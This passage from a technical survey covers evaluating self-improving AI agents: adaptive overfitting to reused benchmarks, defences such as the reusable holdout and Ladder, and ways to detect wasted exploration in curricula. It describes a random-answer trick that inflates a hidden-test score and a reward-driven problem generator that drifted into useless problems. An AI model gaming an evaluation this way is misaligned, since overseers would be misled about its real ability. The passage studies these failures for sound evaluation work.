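The curse can affect the analysis as well as the system. ParetoRSI-Gym also reports the highest score that any round reached in each subject on the sealed suite. These scores average 2.0 points above those of the version chosen by feedback, and the paper attributes the gap to having to deliver one model for all five subjects. Some of the gap is probably luck. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the highest score among five equally good versions would be about 4 points too high.

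Repeated feedback can do more damage, because later versions can build on the luck of earlier ones. Take a hidden test of 500 yes-or-no questions, and a program that knows nothing about the subject and never sees the questions:

1. The program submits 100 sheets of random answers and receives a score for each. Most score between 46% and 54%.
2. It reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%. Each sheet is now slightly better than chance on this test.
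3. For each question, it takes the majority answer over the 100 sheets and submits the result.

The final sheet will score about 64% on the hidden test but only 50% on new questions. A real agent wouldn't do this deliberately, but an agent that keeps every change that raises its score accumulates small lucky gains in a similar way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains why the usual error bars fail here. They are valid only if the model doesn't depend on the test set, and feedback creates that dependence even if no test question leaks.

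### Making a suite last

The damage depends on how much the search learns from each answer. Let V be the number of different versions that the search could have submitted, counting every path it might have taken after different feedback. A test with n questions will score all of them to within ε of their true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2V/δ) / (2ε²)

Here are the numbers of questions this requires for 20 versions, a tolerance of 5 points and a probability of 95%:

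| What the search learns after each version | Possible versions V | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 20 | 1,337 |
| Accept or reject | about 1 million | 3,510 |
| Accept or reject on each of five benchmarks | about 4 × 10²⁸ | about 14,200 in each |
| The exact score | over 10⁸⁷ | about 41,000 |

If the agent receives only an accept-or-reject answer, each version can lead to two others, so 20 rounds give 2²⁰ − 1 possible versions. If it receives an exact score, each version can lead to thousands. Allowing for every possible version covers the worst case and is more than practice requires, but the counts show why a panel of tests needs care. Giving the agent a separate verdict on every ability helps with diagnosis, but it makes the tests unreliable much sooner than a single verdict on the whole panel, such as "better somewhere and not clearly worse anywhere".

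Two results from 2015 show how to answer more questions safely. One is the reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the researcher sees only the training score and so learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ, the researcher sees the held-out score with random noise added. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) places the reusable holdout among methods that use differential privacy, a way of limiting how much an answer can reveal about the data behind it.

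Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The program with random answer sheets would get the same score almost every time, so it couldn't determine which sheets to reverse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* notes that, for a given accuracy, the Ladder needs a test set about as large as would be needed if all the submissions had been fixed in advance.

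*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* adapts the idea to agents that modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, reveals to the agent only whether a new version was accepted, and sets the standard of proof high enough to cover every possible history of these decisions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that in live experiments, existing frameworks wrongly accepted new versions in up to 20.7% of cases, and that REUSE reduced this to zero.

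Reusing a benchmark often does less harm in practice than theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on old benchmarks have largely carried over to fresh ones. Its proposed explanation is that a model that can be reproduced from a short description can't depend on many details of the test. In experiments with Claude-based research agents on eight datasets, giving the agents access to the validation data itself could push them into overfitting. Letting an agent read the test questions is therefore more worrying than letting it see only its scores, even many times.

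Few hand-made tests have thousands of questions. With 30 competition problems or 89 command-line tasks, no formula will make repeated feedback safe. A sealed suite protects better, and it should be used once for each system, after the researchers have chosen the version to report. Even a sealed suite eventually becomes less reliable as a held-out test, because researchers use the results to design their next system.

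The long-term remedy is to keep adding new tasks. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe a benchmark that started in December 2026 with 45 AI research tasks and will keep adding more. An agent can run a validation script as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test of its final submission. Each model makes three attempts at every task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the average gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Because people choose the tasks, the benchmark tests research skill and not the ability to choose a direction. The same arrangement would work for an agent that chooses its own direction, as long as earlier systems also attempt the new tasks.

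### The objection to steering by objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who both later worked on POET, object to judging a search by a fixed goal. They argue that the steps leading to an ambitious goal rarely resemble it. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but the people who developed them weren't trying to build computers. A search that kept only what looked like progress towards a computer would have discarded vacuum tubes. On this view, a panel of human benchmarks would turn an open-ended system into an ordinary optimiser and lose the discoveries that made it worth running.

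POET's results support part of this. If POET had kept only courses that immediately improved walking on flat ground, it would probably have discarded the courses with stumps, where its crouching agent learned to stand up.

But the objection is to selecting by a goal, and researchers can measure abilities without selecting for them. They can save every version during a run and score the saved versions after it ends, so the scores never influence the search. They still get a curve showing how each ability changed from round to round.

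In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), a coding agent rewrote its own harness for ten generations in two parallel lines. Each line was guided only by its own broad instruction and records of previous attempts at self-improvement, with no benchmark tasks or scores. The researchers then froze the final agent from each line and tested both on three coding benchmarks, using two families of models. The two agents' mean score was higher than the starting agent's score in all six combinations of benchmark and model family.

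For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran two guided searches, which scored every version on ten programming tasks and kept the best. On other tasks, average success across two benchmarks and both model families was 70.0% for the starting agent, 73.3% for SelfSearch, and 73.1% and 72.4% for the two guided searches. SelfSearch, which worked without scores, did at least as well here as the guided searches and was cheaper.

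This result is encouraging, though it doesn't show that steering does harm. The guided searches compared versions on only ten tasks. At a success rate of 80%, that gives a standard error of about 13 points, so their choices among similar versions were almost random. Rewriting a harness is also programming, so it naturally prepares an agent for programming benchmarks. Medicine or physics benchmarks would be a harder test for an agent that practised the same way.

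Yang and colleagues also ran the control that RSI-Env lacked, in which the original agent made every change. On 120 programming tasks, the full method scored 1.7 points higher than this control with one model family and 2.9 points higher with the other. These results are consistent with improved agents being better at improving themselves, but differences this small could be noise.

A benchmark that only measures progress within a run can still be used to select between runs, as when a laboratory starts ten undirected searches, scores them all and continues with the best. The best search's score is then also inflated because it was picked as the highest of ten, and correcting this requires a fresh suite of tasks.

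Avoiding selection altogether also has a drawback. In ParetoRSI-Gym, handing over the last version instead of the one with the best feedback score would have lost more than half of the gain. A sensible compromise is to let the search keep any version that runs, since even one that looks worse can lead to a better one. The feedback suite then serves only to choose the version that people will use when the search ends, and the sealed suite measures how good that version is.

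## How much irrelevant exploration the test can detect

A held-out score measures what an agent can do, not how it spent its training. If half of the curriculum taught the agent nothing useful, the only sign is a lower score than it could have had, and the difference can be surprisingly small.

### What wasted training costs

Suppose that an agent's held-out score rises by the same number of points whenever its useful training grows tenfold. This model is only an illustration, but it has the diminishing returns that most learning curves show:

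score = a + b × log₁₀(useful budget)

The constant a sets the starting level, and b is the number of points that a tenfold increase adds. If the agent spends a share w of its budget on irrelevant exploration, the useful part shrinks to 1 − w of the total, and the number of points lost is

loss = −b × log₁₀(1 − w)

With b = 10, wasting half the training budget lowers the score by 3 points, and wasting nine tenths lowers it by 10. An agent could learn useful skills for the first 30% of its training, spend the other 70% on something irrelevant, such as rearranging silverware, and finish only 5.2 points behind an agent that wasted nothing.

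The test has to separate that loss from noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to get there four times out of five. The smallest waste that the test can reliably detect is therefore

w = 1 − 10^(−2.8 × SE / b)

The table applies this formula to the earlier standard-error example, with more runs and tasks in the lower rows. The last three columns give the smallest detectable waste for a flat, a middling and a steep learning curve:

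| Runs per method | Test tasks | Standard error | b = 5 | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 3.3 points | 99% | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 200 | 2.1 points | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| 64 | 450 | 1.0 point | 72% | 48% | 28% |

With 5 runs, 50 tasks and b = 10, the test would miss a curriculum that wasted half its budget about 85% of the time. A steeper curve makes waste easier to detect, because the lost practice would have helped more, but the test still can't reliably detect small amounts of waste. If the claim covers only a fixed set of tasks, detecting 50% waste at b = 10 takes 28 runs per method, and detecting 10% takes about 1,200.

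These figures assume that the comparison run wastes no training. If it wastes a share v, it leads by b × log₁₀((1 − v)/(1 − w)), so the difference depends only on the ratio of useful training in the two runs. If random tasks waste 97% of an agent's training and a self-generated curriculum wastes 70%, the curriculum scores 10 points higher and would seem efficient to anyone who looked only at its transfer gain. If both waste the same share, the difference is zero, however large that share is. Measuring waste therefore requires a comparison known to waste less, such as training on human-made tasks close to those in the test.

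Real learning curves also level off. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a language model to prove theorems and fitted an S-shaped curve to its progress:

solve rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the starting solve rate, A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation at which half of the rise has happened, and B sets the steepness. If the total rise is 20 points and B = 1, halving the useful computation at the midpoint lowers the solve rate by 3.3 points, but halving it when 95% of the rise is over lowers it by 0.9. On one robot in the quadruped benchmark, nearly every method levelled off about a third of the way through training, so a curriculum could have wasted the other two thirds with almost no effect on its score.

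A researcher can easily replace the assumed slope with a measured one by training the comparison agent on its full budget and again on half of it. The difference between the two scores shows how much wasting half the budget would lower the score, provided that the useless tasks do no harm. If they also make the agent forget useful skills, the score falls further and the waste is easier to detect.

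### An experiment with planted distractions

In most systems, nobody knows how much of the exploration is irrelevant. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on this problem by adding irrelevant tasks themselves. Their agent learned tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They then added 90 repetitive tasks, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones that the agent always failed. A curriculum that picked tasks at random would choose an interesting one just over 1% of the time.

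The second curriculum followed learning progress. The third also had GPT-3, a language model, judge which tasks were interesting given what the agent could already do, and it made the boring ones a thousand times less likely to be chosen. Each curriculum had 10 runs of 100 million steps. These are the median results, counting a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time:

| Curriculum | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Mean success on interesting tasks | Interesting and repetitive tasks learned, out of 105 |
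|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 0.52 | 55 |
| Learning progress and GPT-3's judgement | 14 | 0.78 | 82 |

Learning progress steered the agent away from the impossible tasks, where its success rate never changed. It did not steer the agent away from the repetitive ones, because an agent does get better at tasks like collecting seven pieces of wood.

The waste was easy to detect here because the gap in mean success was 26 points and the 95% intervals were only 4 to 6 points wide. The agents still had a lot to learn, so wasted practice greatly reduced their success. The agent that mostly skipped the repetitive tasks even learned more of them, probably because an agent has to be able to make one iron pickaxe before it can make two.

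However, the 15 test tasks were also training tasks, so this was not a held-out test. The researchers also decided what counted as interesting, and their prompt told GPT-3 part of their definition. One worked example showed that once an agent can collect wood, collecting two or three pieces is boring. A hand-written rule based on the same definition did about as well as GPT-3. The experiment is good evidence that choosing tasks by learning progress can waste a lot of training, but weaker evidence that a language model can recognise waste that nobody has described to it.

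### Newer ways to keep a curriculum relevant

*MAGELLAN* (2025) extends learning progress to very large sets of goals by predicting it for goals a language-model agent has never tried. This helps the agent decide what it can learn next. But even an agent that predicted learning progress perfectly would favour some tasks that are learnable but useless.

Other systems tie their tasks to problems that people wrote. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) started with 146 programming problems that its model couldn't solve in 100 attempts, even after ordinary training. The model writes an easier version of one of these problems, then a harder version of the easier one, and trains on both. After this training, it solved 33.7% of 216 newer problems within 20 attempts. Absolute Zero, which has no such targets, solved 31.2%, and the starting model solved 29.7%.

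The 2.5-point lead over Absolute Zero is weak evidence that the targets helped. From each run, Jana and colleagues picked the saved version that did best on the same 216 problems, and the Absolute Zero figure comes from a single published model with a different training budget. Their system also solved 11 of the 146 target problems at least once, while Absolute Zero solved none. That comparison was unfair because they had already excluded every problem the published Absolute Zero model could solve.

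Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, reward the teacher for the student's measured improvement on hard problems. A task then counts as relevant only if practising it helps, which is close to the word's usual meaning. The method has the same noise problem as a held-out test. Jana and colleagues point out that progress on very hard problems is rare and that measuring it takes repeated rounds of training. The problems used for the reward are also no longer held out, so the final test needs different ones.

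### When a wasteful system passes

A false pass is a good held-out result from a system that wasted much of its training. Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover is nearly a real example.

In their system, a model called the Conjecturer writes a simpler problem related to each unsolved theorem, and a second model, the Solver, attempts both. The Conjecturer gets a higher reward for problems the Solver solves only occasionally. A third model, the Guide, scores each new problem for its relevance to the unsolved theorem and for how clearly it is written. The theorems are written in Lean, which lets a computer check every proof.

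When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted into writing convoluted problems. Eventually, nearly all of them required a proof that at least one of several statements was true, a form that fewer than 10% of the original theorems had. The problems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Yet the fitted final solve rate was 65.5% without the Guide and 67.1% with it. A test with a standard error of 1 point would miss a true difference of 1.6 points nearly two times out of three.

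Such an obvious decline may have had so little effect for several reasons. It became severe only after about 4 million attempted proofs, when the Solver had already done a lot of useful practice. The convoluted problems may also have taught it something. And the solve rate was cumulative, counting every theorem the Solver had ever proved, so it couldn't fall even if the Solver got worse. The Solver also trained on these theorems, so a held-out test might have shown a larger or smaller effect.

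Irrelevant exploration is much easier to detect in another version, which had no Guide and didn't show the Conjecturer any unsolved theorems. The Conjecturer generated many difficult problems, but they were "completely useless" for solving more of the target theorems. This version did no better than a Solver trained only on the original theorems, while the full system's fitted final solve rate was 7% higher.

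Old skills can also keep a score up. Suppose a coding model improves by 10 points in its first week and then practises useless puzzles for a month. If the puzzles do no harm, the model still scores 10 points higher than when it started, and a single test at the end can't distinguish this from a month of slow but useful progress.

A system can also pass if its drift harms performance only on tasks the test doesn't cover. For example, a science test alone would not have shown that the undirected RSI-Env agent scored lower on factual questions.

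### When useful exploration looks wasted

The opposite error is to dismiss exploration that was worth doing. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, show how easily this could happen. They gave an agent in Craftax 256 goals and made one the target. In separate experiments, the target was to reach the dungeon, defeat a skeleton, hold 64 pieces of wood or place a furnace.

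Agents that trained only on their target had a success rate of zero at the end of training, on all four targets. Before training a different group of agents, the researchers had a language model estimate which goals would help with which others, and when the agent would be ready for each. Their curriculum then favoured goals that the target seemed to depend on. After about 1.5 billion steps, these were the mean success rates over five runs:

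| Target | Target only | Learning progress | Learning progress and the model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

Success varied a lot between runs, but direct training scored zero, so it is hard to argue that practice on other goals was a distraction.

Whether a task is irrelevant depends on what the agent has to do later. In the best run on the wood target, the agent spent much of its early training collecting smaller amounts of wood, almost the same kind of task that Zhang and colleagues had counted as boring. Collecting ever more wood helps an agent work up to 64 pieces, though it distracts one that needs to make an iron pickaxe.

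Pappalardo and colleagues express the value of practising a task as the sum of three parts: the agent's improvement on that task, its immediate improvement on other tasks, and whatever the practice adds to later learning. The first two parts are weighted by how much people care about each task. A task is irrelevant only if the sum is zero or less. Someone who reads a description of the task mostly sees the first part, and a test soon after the practice misses the third. POET's course with stumps would have failed such an early test.

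Language models make this mistake too. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, some tasks differed only by a synonym, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". GPT-3 labelled the second version boring once the agent had learned the first. But the agent didn't understand English, so it had to learn that the two phrases meant the same thing. It learned 307 tasks with GPT-3's labels and 389 with a rule that kept the synonyms. When the researchers explained the agent's limitation in GPT-3's prompt, the agent learned 393.

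It may be especially hard to recognise things whose value lies in what they make possible. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, asked a language model to rate entries in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. The model saw only the statement of each theorem. In pairs where only one theorem was on its file's list of main results, the model rated the listed one higher 76% of the time. For definitions the figure was 55%, barely better than guessing. Ranking definitions by how much later work used them did better, at 68%. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, is old by now, and a newer one might do better. But mathematicians value definitions largely for what others later do with them, and stepping stones are valuable for the same reason.

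A discovery may also be valuable in a way that no test task covers. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that today's language models may not share a universal sense of what is interesting, and that a truly autonomous system may need to make progress in areas where people's intuition hasn't led them to look. If a system exploring simulated chemistry found a useful new reaction, its score on a set of textbook questions might not improve, and that low score would be accurate but a bad reason to shut the system down.

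### Planting distractors

Held-out scores alone can't rule out either error, so researchers need other evidence about how a system spends its training. They could, for example, adapt OMNI's design and plant tasks known to be useless.

The planted tasks can be used to measure two things. The first is how wasted training affects the held-out score. The agent is forced to use 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its training on the planted tasks, and the held-out score is recorded each time. This gives a measured version of the loss formula. The second is whether the system avoids waste by itself. The same tasks are put in its pool, and the system chooses which to train on. The logs record exactly how much training it does on the planted tasks, so this measurement doesn't depend on noisy test scores.

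The planted tasks should be learnable, because many curricula already ignore impossible ones. They should include several kinds, and the instructions to any language-model judge shouldn't describe them. If the system writes its own tasks, the researchers can add a few useless ones to the archive it takes examples from, then count how many similar tasks it writes.

Passing the test shows only that a system avoids distractions its testers could think of. The Conjecturer wasted effort on convoluted theorems, a distraction few people would have included in a test.

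### Retraining without one family of tasks

Researchers who retrain without a suspect family of tasks can either reduce the total amount of training or keep it the same by training more on the remaining tasks. If they reduce it and the score stays the same, there is no sign that the family helped. If they train more on the remaining tasks and the score rises, the family was a worse use of training than those tasks, though it may still have taught the agent something.

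Removing a small family usually reveals little. In the model with b = 10, suppose a family takes up a fifth of the budget and is as useful as everything else. Removing it lowers the score by only 1 point, too little for any test in the table to detect. The check works best on a very large family, or on one that teaches something the agent can't learn elsewhere. Families that seem to teach the same skill should be removed together.

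Jana and colleagues ran a removal experiment of this kind. Their system normally changes a problem's difficulty by altering either its inputs and outputs or the underlying algorithm. When they allowed only changes to the algorithm, the score on the 216 test problems barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.5%, but the number of hard target problems solved across three runs fell from 11 to 4. The counts are small, and the three runs of the full system had solved 6, 3 and 3 problems, so chance could explain part of the drop. Still, someone who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the removed tasks had no effect. A removal experiment should therefore include the tests that the removed family was most likely to help with.

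### Asking people to classify the tasks

People can also read a sample of the generated tasks and mark each as directly useful, plausible preparation for something useful, or neither. Tasks should be sampled in proportion to training time, because a system may write thousands of tasks and spend most of its training on fifty. With 200 tasks, the estimated share in any category has a margin of error of at most 7 percentage points, so this method estimates waste far more precisely than a held-out score can.

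That margin doesn't cover the raters' mistakes, but researchers can partly correct for these. Let q be the share of tasks that raters call irrelevant, s the share of truly irrelevant tasks that they call irrelevant, and f the share of useful tasks that they wrongly call irrelevant. Then the true share of waste is

w = (q − f) / (s − f)

Mixing planted distractors into the sample gives an estimate of s, and including tasks that removal experiments have shown to matter gives an estimate of f. If the raters call 60% of the tasks irrelevant, recognise 90% of the distractors and reject 30% of the useful tasks, the corrected estimate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. Its margin of error is about 11 points if s and f are known exactly, and wider if they are estimated from a small set of known examples.

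A language model could label far more tasks, but its labels may differ from a person's. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 18 mathematics problems by people and by 12 language models. The models' average ratings of interest tracked people's fairly well, with squared correlations (R²) of about 0.48 to 0.78, compared with 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. However, the models' interest ratings were much more closely tied to difficulty than people's were. The squared correlation between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 within individual people and was 0.9 or higher in the reasoning models. A model that rates hard problems as interesting could easily give convoluted theorems high ratings.

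Judging problems on more specific criteria than interest helps. Bailey and colleagues asked their Guide to judge relevance and clarity. They read generated problems over a long trial run and revised the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new fault. The Guide then kept the problems close to the original theorems in length and form. But the Conjecturer was also being trained to produce problems the Guide would rate highly, and Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises for it. People therefore need to keep reading new samples throughout training.

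### Following the gain over time

Testing saved versions throughout a run helps show when useful learning slowed. In Pappalardo and colleagues' skeleton experiment, the curriculum with the language model's estimates reached 50% success earlier than the one with learning progress alone in every matched pair of runs, but both finished at about the same level. Testing only at the end would not have shown the extra training that the slower curriculum needed.

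It's better to plot the held-out score against the logarithm of the total budget, alongside the same curve for the comparison system, than to plot points gained per unit of budget. The total includes discarded tasks and helper models. Points gained per unit of budget fall even when none of the budget is wasted. With b = 10, going from 1 to 2 billion steps adds 3 points, and so does going from 2 to 4 billion. The gain per billion steps halves, although the agent is learning exactly as the model predicts.

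On that graph, a constant share of waste lowers the whole line without changing its slope, so only a comparison with a less wasteful system can reveal it. The line bends downwards if the share of waste grows, but also if the agent approaches the limit of what it can learn or the test tasks become too easy. An experimenter can distinguish these causes by training two copies of a version saved just after the bend, one on the system's own tasks and the other on human-made tasks, with equal budgets. If only the second copy improves on the held-out test, the agent could still learn, but its own curriculum had stopped providing useful tasks.
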